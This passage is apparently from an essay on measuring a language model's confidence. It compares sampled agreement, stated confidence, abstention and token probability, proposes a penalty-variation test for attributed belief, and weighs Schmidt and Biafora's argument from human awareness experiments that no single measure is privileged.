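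| Control of behaviour | No preference | Abstention, and any signal that changes it when altered | Any signal that changes several behaviours when altered |
| Authority | No preference | No preference | Stated confidence in a person, no preference in a model |
| Independent agreement | Sampled agreement, with weak support from abstention | No preference | Sampled agreement, with weak support from abstention |

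The 55% agreement rate is a sensible but rough starting point for predicting whether the name is right. With only 20 samples, the true rate could plausibly be from 34% to 74%. The model may also give the same wrong name repeatedly. A better method is to check how often similar past answers, with about 55% agreement and 95% stated confidence, were right. If 65% were, then 65% is the best estimate, rather than 55% or 95%.

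The obvious way to predict whether the model will abstain again is to repeat the same prompt and count how often it abstains. If the penalty changes, the researcher needs to know how the model responds to penalties, which none of the four numbers measures.

Attributing a degree of belief is harder. If we say the model believes the name to a degree of 0.55, we claim that this one number explains several things it does. We can test the claim by varying the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that was 55% sure and maximized its expected score would switch from answering to abstaining at a penalty of about 1.2 points. If this model switches near there, its decisions are consistent with 55% confidence. If it still abstains when the penalty is only 0.1 points, where 10% confidence would justify answering, the abstention reflects general caution and is weak evidence about its belief.

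Suppose the model's decisions do fit 55%, but it still states 95% however researchers word the request. Then the best description is that it samples answers and takes risks as if it were 55% sure, but states 95%. Calling either figure its real degree of belief wouldn't improve any prediction.

### Is any measure privileged?

Schmidt and Biafora make the best case for the view that no measure deserves priority in general. They argue that people answer each question about a stimulus by combining a small set of cues, and that they use different sets for different questions. Someone asked whether a hidden shape was a square or a diamond may rely on a flicker in one corner without ever seeing the shape, and may use other cues when asked how clear it was. Replacing either measure with the other would therefore usually lose information.

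Schmidt and Biafora support this with an experiment by Koster and colleagues, who asked 24 trained observers about a shape shown for 24 milliseconds before a mask. As the delay before the mask grew, people became worse on average at telling which shape it was, and they saw it expand less often. But when the mask had a different shape, they saw it rotate more often. Schmidt and Biafora prove that a single source of conscious information can't produce such opposite changes if it pushes both measures the same way, so no single number could represent how aware people were.

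Applied to a language model, this argument implies that no single measure is the model's true confidence, because token probability, sampled agreement, stated confidence and abstention each combine different information. In the same way, neither expansion nor rotation is the true awareness of a shape.

This is a persuasive objection to looking for one best measure for every purpose, but it doesn't make all measures equally good for a particular purpose. Researchers can use an answer key to determine which signal best predicts errors on a given set of questions. Schmidt and Biafora don't treat all measures as equally good either. They insist that a measure of awareness must concern the feature that produced the effect, which is the rule of relevance.

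The proof also requires two measures that move in opposite directions. Most conflicts between measures in language models are differences in level, weak correlations, or cases where one measure is much more accurate than another, and a single noisy quantity can produce all of these. The argument would apply fully if, for example, making questions harder reliably lowered the agreement among a model's sampled answers while raising its stated confidence in the same answers.
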